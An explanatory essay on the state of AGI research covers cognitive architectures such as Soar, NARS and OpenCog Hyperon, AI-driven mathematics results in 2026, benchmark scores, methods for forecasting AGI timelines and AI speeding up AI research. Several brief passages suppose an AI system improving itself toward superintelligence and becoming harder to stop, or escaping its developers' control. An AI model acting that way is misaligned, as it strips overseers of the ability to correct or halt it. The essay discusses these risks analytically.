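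The criteria for the count were loose. A project qualified as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post that showed no progress, and some of the projects had never said they were building AGI. The count probably leaves out some projects, though, because the researchers searched mainly in English and could find only public ones. They guessed that about six more had not gone public.

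Counting projects also hides large differences in size. Most of the 72 were small or medium-sized, and a small one had about five full-time staff or fewer. The largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were attempts to simulate brains, and both have since ended. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough guide to a project's ability to build AGI but warned that it could mislead. They did not assess whether any of the designs would work.

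Most of the projects had no visible activity on safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. Academic projects, which mostly said they wanted to advance knowledge, did the least. A cluster of companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity were the most active.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless they explicitly aimed at AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. This is the survey's most important limit for judging what AGI research has produced. Its 72 projects include OpenAI and DeepMind but not the Google researchers outside DeepMind who in 2017 invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The list therefore misses much of the research that made OpenAI's and DeepMind's later models possible. It also omits Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021.

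### Cognitive architectures

Many of the first group's projects are cognitive architectures, or designs for a whole mind. They specify what kinds of memory the mind has, how it learns and how it chooses what to do next.

ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, is among the best-known cognitive architectures. It works largely by rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". When several rules fit, the program uses an equation to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each, and applies the rule with the highest value. Other equations determine whether it can recall a fact and how long recall takes. Researchers write a separate model inside the architecture for each task, such as solving a puzzle, remembering a text or controlling aircraft, and compare its results with those of people doing the same task.

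ACT-R is therefore mainly a contribution to psychology. By this standard, a model succeeds if it is as slow as a person and makes the same mistakes, but such a model does not outperform people. Because researchers have to write a model for each task, ACT-R is also far from a system that could learn an unfamiliar job by itself.

Soar, led by John Laird at the University of Michigan, is designed more to solve problems than to imitate people. Ideally it would use all its knowledge on every task, but a system with a lot of knowledge can't do that and still act quickly, so its designers settle for an approximation. When Soar can't determine its next step, it creates a subgoal, works on that, and stores the solution as a new rule. The designers call this "chunking", and for many years it was the only way Soar learned. They have since added several other methods, including reinforcement learning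 and a memory for past events. A spin-off company, SoarTech, advertises military uses, which Fitzgerald and colleagues considered incremental improvements to existing tactics.

Wang's own system, NARS, is built on the principle that a mind never has enough knowledge or time. It learns its premises from experience, revises them as evidence comes in, and gives the best answer it can find in the time available, whereas ordinary logic takes its premises for granted and draws certain conclusions from them. Wang is developing NARS in four stages, each with a more expressive language and more rules of inference. The interpretation of "general" behind NARS requires only that a system be able to *try* any problem it can represent, not that it solve every problem humans can solve. This definition is coherent, but a system could meet it and still be bad at nearly everything.

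Wang's online guide to the field, last updated in February 2026, describes all three projects as still very active. This is weak evidence that they are, because the guide describes SNePS and MicroPsi the same way, and Fitzgerald and colleagues classed both as inactive in 2020, when the leaders of SNePS had retired. The guide consists mostly of the projects' own statements of their aims. It has no scores for comparing them with one another or with ChatGPT, which it also lists.

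AERA, an architecture from Reykjavik University, improves itself by building more useful models of its own experience, within limits that its designers set. This is much milder than an AI designing its successor. The team behind AERA describes it as the only system in existence that achieves "bounded recursive self-improvement", which would be alarming if taken at face value.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

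OpenCog, which Goertzel leads, is probably the most ambitious of these projects. Its hypothesis is that a particular design, fully implemented and run on a reasonably large network of computers, will produce AGI at the human level and eventually beyond. The design isn't finished, so the hypothesis hasn't been tested.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version of the OpenCog system, rewritten mostly from scratch. Its central component is Atomspace, a web of linked items that can hold any kind of knowledge. Programs in a purpose-built language, MeTTa, read and change this web. One part of the system reasons about uncertain facts, another divides computing time among competing tasks, and a third evolves new programs by variation and selection. These parts share Atomspace, so each can in principle build on the others' results.

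Progress on Hyperon has been slow. In 2024 the project's code repository, TrueAGI's *hyperon-experimental*, still described it as "pre-alpha", meaning not yet ready even for early testing. The first alpha version came out in November 2025, when Goertzel, quoted in Robotics and Automation News, described it as a place for developers to experiment. Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, asked what the alpha contained and whether it could run on the decentralised network that the project's backers had unveiled alongside it. The answers were that it contained versions of Atomspace and of the software that runs MeTTa, and that it could "not yet" run on the network.

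In May 2026 Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that the infrastructure existed "in early but scalable form" and that the full architecture still had to be built on top of it. He nevertheless thought that human-level AGI could arrive in as little as 12 to 18 months. One of the project's more practical products is OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's memory and symbolic reasoning. The combination may work well, but if it does, it will be hard to tell how much Hyperon contributed.

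Goertzel argues that nobody else is building such a system because companies want quick returns. A chatbot improves gradually, whereas a cognitive architecture has many parts and produces results only when all of them work together. He may be right, but if results come only at the end, decades without them can't count against the theory, and outsiders can't tell a design that is nearly finished from one that was never going to work.

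Another argument for this kind of project is that thinking involves manipulating symbols, as logic and grammar do, and that neural networks can't do this properly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reviews evidence that they largely can. For instance, with the right training, a network can learn a formal language from a few examples. The paper argues that symbolic systems are still valuable for describing human thought, but that neural networks provide an increasingly complete account of how brains carry it out. Supporters of symbolic AI can reply that symbolic systems generated the data these networks learned from.

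### Alternatives from within deep learning

Some critics of language models also work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and wants to build world models instead. A world model is usually trained on video and predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, rather than the next word in a text. LeCun's version predicts a simplified description of the scene and ignores details that are unpredictable and don't matter, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and picks the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

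In 2025 LeCun's team at Meta used such a model, V-JEPA 2, to get robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories the model had not seen before. Robots often struggle in new places, so this was a real result, though modest compared with the aim. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, Goertzel names LeCun's approach and Hyperon as possible ways past the limits of scaling. The article describes AGI in 2026 as "possible, not probable".

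François Chollet, formerly of Google, favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that accounts for a few examples and then applies it to new cases. Given that 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7, for example, the computer might find the rule "double it and add one" and answer 9 for 4. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so Chollet wants neural networks to guide the search.

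So far Chollet has had more influence through the ARC-AGI tests, which are meant to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The third, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar environments without any instructions in words, and the agent has to work out the goal and how everything behaves. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

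ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. But the result counts against the view that learning new skills from scratch would require something very different from the scaling companies' models. It also suggests that part of the model's apparent weakness came from the software around it.

A newer company, Sapient Intelligence, claims that its HRM-Text model gets competitive results from far less training because its design separates reasoning from the production of language. The company says that the model learned from 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that the usual amount is 4 trillion to 36 trillion, or 100 to 900 times as much, and that anyone could repeat the training in a day for about $1,000. These are the company's claims about its own small model. If the method also worked for much more powerful models,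 many more people could afford to build a dangerous system.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The scaling companies' most striking results so far are in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* puts the number of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September 2026 in the hundreds. The best known are these:

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Solved by |
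|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes, on the motion of fluids, in a version with an outside force | An internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one | An OpenAI model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
| By late November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science | Anthropic |

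The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many other results in mathematics hold only if it is true. Few people expected a proof so soon. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Terence Tao, perhaps the world's leading mathematician, had suggested only a month earlier that humans and AI might prove it by 2050.

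Anthropic says Claude had already tried to settle the hypothesis in August. It failed but found a partial result along the way, offered to write this up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude worked on the November proof with Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

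Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, so no human could have checked it by reading it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of the argument follows from basic axioms. The kernel is conventional software that follows fixed rules, so it can't accept an argument just because it sounds plausible, as a person or a language model might.

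Such a proof can therefore be wrong only if the kernel has a bug or the code proves something slightly different from the famous problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities checked for kernel bugs by running the proof through several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The whole process took a day.

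The proof has since shrunk to about 76,000 lines. Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic shortened it using Claude, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians.

These results show that AI can do original work at or beyond the level of the best humans in at least one demanding field, but not how far that ability extends. Mathematics suits this sort of AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, which helps in training and lets a model discard its failed attempts. OpenAI also put its Navier–Stokes result into Lean, a program that checks proofs, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day. Companies have no similar program for checking whether a new strategy is sound.

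A proof can also be correct before anyone fully understands it. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" by the Riemann result but pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. If that is typical, some of AI's advantage in mathematics comes from persistence and breadth. But the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

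### Exams and paid work

Outside mathematics, two tests give a rough idea of how fast the scaling companies' models have improved.

In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across the sciences, mathematics and the humanities. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

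The improvement is large but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Phan and colleagues removed questions that the leading models at the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Those models also had to answer from memory, whereas Fable 5.2 had tools. A fairer comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2% with tools in September 2026.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning on questions that have a single, checkable answer. It doesn't test the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, or to do work that takes weeks and changes direction along the way. Phan and colleagues said that a high score would not on its own be a sign of AGI or of the ability to do research independently.

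The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It consists of projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video production. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer had, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement.

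This test is harder to pass on knowledge alone, because the agent has to deliver finished work, and one corrupted file or badly drawn room can spoil it. Work that is almost good enough counts as a failure, so the index may understate how useful the agents are to someone willing to fix their mistakes. But the index leaves out teamwork, back-and-forth with clients, and physical work. These make up much of what people do for a living, so a score of 41.3% means the agents can do far less than 41.3% of all jobs.

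GPT-6 Astra, whose release led Huang and Brockman to announce the arrival of AGI, scored only about 21% on the same index in Anthropic's comparison, which means it fell short of a professional on nearly four out of five freelance projects. OpenAI reports that the model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but its freelance results make it hard to call AGI by the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

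### Progress without AGI

In 2006 Wang and Goertzel were already answering the objection that AGI research is not fruitful. Twenty years later, the objection still partly applies to the projects they had in mind, which have produced theories of mind, useful models of human behaviour and a lot of software, but little sign of a machine that can do any kind of task. It does not apply to the scaling companies, which have produced remarkable things even though they have fallen short of AGI by most definitions.

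So neither group's record is a good guide to the other's prospects. The long struggle to build OpenCog is no reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be slow, and a proof by Claude does not bring Hyperon closer to completion. Goertzel blurs this distinction when he counts the release of Anthropic's Mythos model as one of the signs that the singularity is near, while arguing in the same essay that such models can't become AGI without a different architecture. His position is consistent, since he expects neural networks to be a key component of the final system, but this evidence of progress comes from a method he thinks is insufficient.

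The two kinds of project would also raise different safety problems. Goertzel wants AGI whose reasoning people can inspect, which might help them see what the system is trying to do. But he also wants it to upgrade itself to superintelligence, and it might then be harder to stop. The scaling companies' models already do mathematics and freelance work, but they have no such readable design.

Alpöge did not need AGI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A criminal might not need AGI to break into a bank, and an AI system might not need to be AGI to escape its developers' control. Whether current research matters for the next few years therefore depends on what particular systems can do, even if none of them ever qualifies as AGI.

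## How to judge the distance to something never built

Someone who says that AGI is close may mean that few steps remain or that little time remains. A single missing idea can take fifty years to find, while a long list of routine problems might take three years if enough people and machines work on them. Nobody knows what steps remain before AGI.

In principle, the time left is the distance left divided by the rate of progress, but what AI has achieved so far is only the distance already covered. Suppose researchers have solved ten of the problems on the way to AGI in the past ten years. At the same speed, they would need two more years if there were twelve problems in all, and ninety if there were a hundred. The ten solved problems would look the same in either case. The speed could also change, because the later problems may be harder, or better tools may help researchers solve them faster.

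### The monkey and the moon

The first-step fallacy is to treat a limited early success as the start of a path that leads to the goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's earliest and most persistent critics, takes the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used it about the AI optimists of the 1960s. Dreyfus compared the mistake to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The monkey is higher than before and can climb further, but only to the top of the tree, and nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket.

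The warning applied well to the early AI research it was first aimed at. Müller and Bostrom recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the field's founders soon promised human-level AI within a few decades. Programs that followed hand-written rules did well on small, tidy problems but did not develop into general intelligence.

But if early success doesn't show that a project will reach its goal, that is no reason to think it won't. Dreyfus sometimes went beyond pointing out this fallacy. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done.

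The natural reply today is that AI now has more than one early success. The same few models have been getting better for years at mathematics, programming, exams and freelance work. The steadiness of these gains proves less than people tend to think, since a method can improve steadily right up to its limit, as a monkey can climb at a steady pace until it reaches the top of the tree. The breadth of the gains is better evidence, because if a single method keeps working on very different tasks, any limit that stops it has to be something those tasks have in common.

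AI progress may not extend beyond work that a computer can check, which is where many of the most impressive results are. Redwood Research's 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems often complete very large software engineering ("SWE") tasks, but its title limits the claim to tasks that are easy to verify.

Some kinds of evidence would help to settle this:

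- Gains in checkable work might or might not be followed by gains in work that only people can judge. The rise on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges assess the results, suggests that some do follow.
- Models might or might not cope with kinds of task that nobody prepared them for. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they increasingly can.
- One general improvement might raise many abilities at once, or engineers might have to patch each weakness separately. Patching would look more like a collection of trees.
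- A particular failure might persist through several generations of otherwise much better models. If they all remained unable to learn lastingly from experience, for example, that would look like a treetop.

The evidence so far makes a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon a poor comparison for current AI, but it doesn't establish that the present method will reach AGI, because progress could stall before then.

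### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the opposite warning in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that fire alarms work mainly by making it socially safe to leave, since an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He expects there to be signs of AGI, but he thinks all of them will be open to argument, so people who wait for an unmistakable one will wait too long.

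He also argues that "fifty years away" often means little more than "I don't see how to do it". A researcher can fail to see how whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Most researchers are in an even worse position to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and they aren't on that team.

At a conference where a panel of prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50% to 60% on these puzzles, and the forecast was that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%. The forecast had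 not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote about the exchange, but his point was that the panel had hesitated, when people who know what AI can't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it can't do in two.

For historical evidence, he cites three famous scientists and inventors who each thought a breakthrough in their own field was far off when it was near. Some of these stories are better supported than others.

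Yudkowsky says that in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that flight was fifty years away. Wilbur gave this account himself in a Paris speech in November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, but that was seven years after the event, and the number varies between accounts. In another recollection, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur says he predicted that people would fly, but that it would "not be within our lifetime", while Orville remembered the figure as "a thousand years".

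In every version, the brothers were discouraged because their 1901 glider had produced too little lift. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they went home to Dayton almost ready to give up, then built a wind tunnel to test model wings. By mid-December they had traced much of the trouble to a single number in the standard formula for lift, which engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. Flight had seemed decades away largely because of one wrong number, and they found it within months. Wilbur had been more hopeful earlier. In a 1900 letter quoted in American Heritage's *The First To Fly*, he was sure that, once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved".

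In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about atomic fission, but fission was not discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford was discussing the bombardment of atoms with accelerated protons. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, considers his remark perfectly reasonable in that context, because the method uses far more energy than it releases. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he also limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal".

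So Rutherford was right about the method he knew. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and thought of a different method that same day, a chain reaction in which neutrons released by one atom would set off other atoms. It first worked on 2 December 1942. The story is a weak example of a scientist misjudging the date, but it shows why knowing that something is impossible with present methods does little to help predict when it will be achieved.

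Yudkowsky writes that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he achieved the first one. The anecdote comes from Szilard, who recalled that Fermi responded to the idea with "Nuts!". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares later told it this way in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*.

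Giving a chain reaction a 10% chance is the same as giving 90% odds against it, but Fermi's "ten per cent" hardly sounds like a confident denial. The estimate was also defensible. A chain reaction depended on whether a splitting uranium atom released extra neutrons, and nobody knew that at the end of January 1939, according to a first-hand recollection recorded by Web of Stories. Fermi's mistake was to treat 10% as negligible. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not a remote possibility if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi may have said "fifty years" as late as 1940, but admits that he has lost the citation, so that claim is best ignored.

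### The cases nobody retells

These three stories are famous because the breakthrough came soon afterwards, and people rarely retell correct predictions that something was remote. The history of flight also has plenty of the opposite mistake, expecting success too soon. *The Early History of the Airplane*, by the Wright brothers, describes "high hope that the age of flying was at hand" at one time between 1885 and 1900. Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, the French government's machine failed, and Otto Lilienthal died in a glider. In AI, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked experts' forecasts of particular milestones and found six that were too early and six that were too late.

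We therefore can't learn from these stories how often experts are too pessimistic, or by how much. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on knowing that. He accepts that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away, and claims only that an invention feels just as remote when it is near. Even a few examples can support that claim. But the 1890s suggest that the feeling that an invention is near is just as unreliable, so anyone who rejects the feeling of remoteness as evidence should reject both.

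More recent examples come from within AI. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviews predictions they had made about software engineering on 14 January 2026. About a month later, the predictions already felt "much too conservative", even though the forecaster was close to the data and looking less than a year ahead. Similarly, Terence Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be resolved by 2050, and it was resolved a month later.

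One reader's comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls, so it is rational to keep giving the same estimate. Another commenter, who thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, argued that seeing no sign of a breakthrough is weak evidence that none has happened, even though a leading laboratory might have made one in secret. The next two methods are attempts to judge how strong such evidence is.

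### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to use judgements about past progress instead of impressions of the future. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, he asked people with about twenty years in an area of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. His own answer for the areas he knew was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

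The calculation divides 20 years by the share covered, then subtracts the 20 years already spent. If a field has covered 5% of the distance, the whole journey takes 400 years and 380 remain. Hanson kept adding answers until 2017, and applying the same arithmetic to some of them gives:

| Expert and field | Year asked | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
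| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanation that humans can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson's question has an advantage, because experts know the past of their field far better than its future. He also asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since with hindsight one can always pick out some area in which progress has been great.

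The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ("HLAI" is human-level AI) extrapolated timelines from the progress estimates of Hanson's roughly 15 experts and of 107 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Counting from 2020, the median was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 for the larger group. Experience explains part of the gap. Estimates from researchers with under ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, and estimates from those with at least twenty implied 142, though there were only eight people in the latter group. The newcomers might have been too easily impressed, or most of the progress might have been recent, in which case the veterans were averaging in a long slow period. In the larger survey, 67% said progress was accelerating.

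The answers in Hanson's sample also conflicted with the dates experts gave. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that experts tended to expect human-level AI in thirty or forty years, while their subfields had apparently covered only 5% or 10% of the distance in the past twenty years. One possible explanation she gave was that so few people had answered the question about distance.

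A more basic problem is the assumption that equal shares of the distance take equal amounts of time. Savings that grow by 10% a year take 24 years to grow from a tenth of a target to the full amount, no matter how long the first tenth took. Progress in AI could look like this if ability depends on computing power and computing power grows by a constant percentage. If computing power grows a thousandfold every 20 years, the 372 more years of business as usual implied by a constant pace would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁵, and it is hard to believe that matching a human brain requires that much more.

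### Counting the years without AGI

The other method does not rely on anyone's judgment of how far the field has come. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not yet arrived. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is to arrive by the end of 2036. The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

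Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. Nobody knows the chance of success per trial, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate.

The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then takes the share of successes as the chance that the next trial succeeds. If each year of AGI research is a trial, 64 years of failure give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. But the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

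Davidson's remedy is to start with more imaginary failures. Let there be *k* imaginary trials with one success, so that the chance on the first real trial is 1/*k*. After *n* real failures, there has been one success in *k* + *n* trials, and the chance on the next trial is 1/(*k* + *n*). The chance that it fails is therefore

(*k* + *n* − 1) / (*k* + *n*).

If it does fail, there is one more failure to count, and the chance that the following trial fails is (*k* + *n*) / (*k* + *n* + 1). To find the chance that *m* trials in a row all fail, multiply *m* such fractions together. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, leaving

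(*k* + *n* − 1) / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this:

***m* / (*n* + *k* + *m* − 1).**

Davidson's central value for *k* is 300. From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those 16 years is 16 / (64 + 300 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule, with *k* = 2, gives 16/81, or about 20%.

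The comparison shows how much the result depends on *k*. Setting *n* to 0 and *m* to *k* − 1 makes the formula exactly one half, so choosing *k* = 300 means assuming that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. The 64 failures then lower the chance per year only from 1/300 to 1/364. As Davidson points out, the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. Anyone who puts the figure far below 5% must be relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

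Davidson chose *k* by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects. For example, eleven past scientific and technical achievements took a median of 75 years. He considers all these comparisons weak and favours a range for *k* from 100 to 1,000. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, calls the method "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial that could be given a sensible probability.

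A calendar year is also an odd unit, since a year of research in 1960 involved a handful of people and feeble computers. Davidson therefore tries other definitions of a trial: a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that researchers have done, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, which packs more trials into the years before 2036. To see the effect, suppose that those 16 years contained as many trials as the previous 64. With *k* still at 300, the chance would be 64 / (64 + 300 + 64 − 1), or about 15%. (A full calculation would also change *k*, which depends on the size of a trial.) Davidson's own results for AGI by 2036 were:

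| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Low, central and high refer to the first-trial chance. The last column counts failures only from 2000, about when a brain's worth of computing power became affordable, so fewer failures pull its estimates down. Davidson weighed all these versions together, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

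### What later progress does to the estimates

Hanson's method has held up badly for language. At the pace Husfeldt reported in 2017, programs would have needed about 4,000 years to explain things to people as well as a human can. Language models may still explain some things worse than a good teacher does, but 4,000 years now seems far too long an estimate for them to catch up. The estimates assumed that each subfield would advance separately at a steady pace, but then one kind of neural network advanced several of them together. Robotic grasping has changed less, which is a reason to keep asking about fields separately, even if the years in the table's last column mean very little.

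Davidson's method has the opposite problem, because progress has no effect on its estimate. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The formula then gives 10 / (70 + 300 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. The estimate will have fallen by more than a third in six years, even though AI has advanced far beyond writing passable paragraphs, and it would have fallen just as much if AI had not improved. Counting computing power instead of years doesn't fix this, because all the extra computing since 2020 counts as more failed trials.

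Davidson listed this omission among the method's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought it made the near-term figures too high, since AI was then nowhere near AGI. It now probably makes them too low. He meant the result as a prior, a starting probability to adjust in light of other evidence, and that adjustment now matters most. Suppose the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds of 10 to 369 become 100 to 369, and the probability rises from 2.6% to about 21%. Nobody can measure that factor of ten. Someone who thinks language models aren't a path to AGI would put the factor close to one and the probability still at about 3%.

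## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so progress may be speeding up. If it is, dividing the remaining distance to AGI by the past rate overestimates the time left. Suppose AGI is ten years away at last year's pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, AGI is five years away. If the pace doubles every year, the first year brings two years' worth of progress, the second four and the third eight, so AGI arrives halfway through the third year.

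AI speeding up AI research matters more for near-term risk than any benchmark record, because it leaves people less time to test each model, find its flaws and agree on what to do. Faster research could also help with safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives this as one reason for automating research, but adds that the company can't assume alignment progress will keep up.

### The loop and its bottlenecks

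The feedback loop works like this:

1. A company trains a model that is good at programming and at running computers.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results.
3. They get through more ideas in a month than they could before.
4. The ideas that work go into the next model.
5. The next model can do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

The loop can stall wherever AI doesn't help. Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other half alone. A project that took 100 days now takes 5 + 50 = 55, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

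1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. OpenAI makes the same point about its own staff, expecting the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of their effort.

Computing power could be a bottleneck. AI agents can propose many experiments, but each experiment needs chips, and one on a large model may occupy many chips for weeks. Small experiments need fewer chips, but their results don't always hold for large models. Data could also run short, particularly for skills that a computer can't check automatically.

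The remaining candidate is judgement, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing on the available chips. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, publicly tested something close to this using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed.

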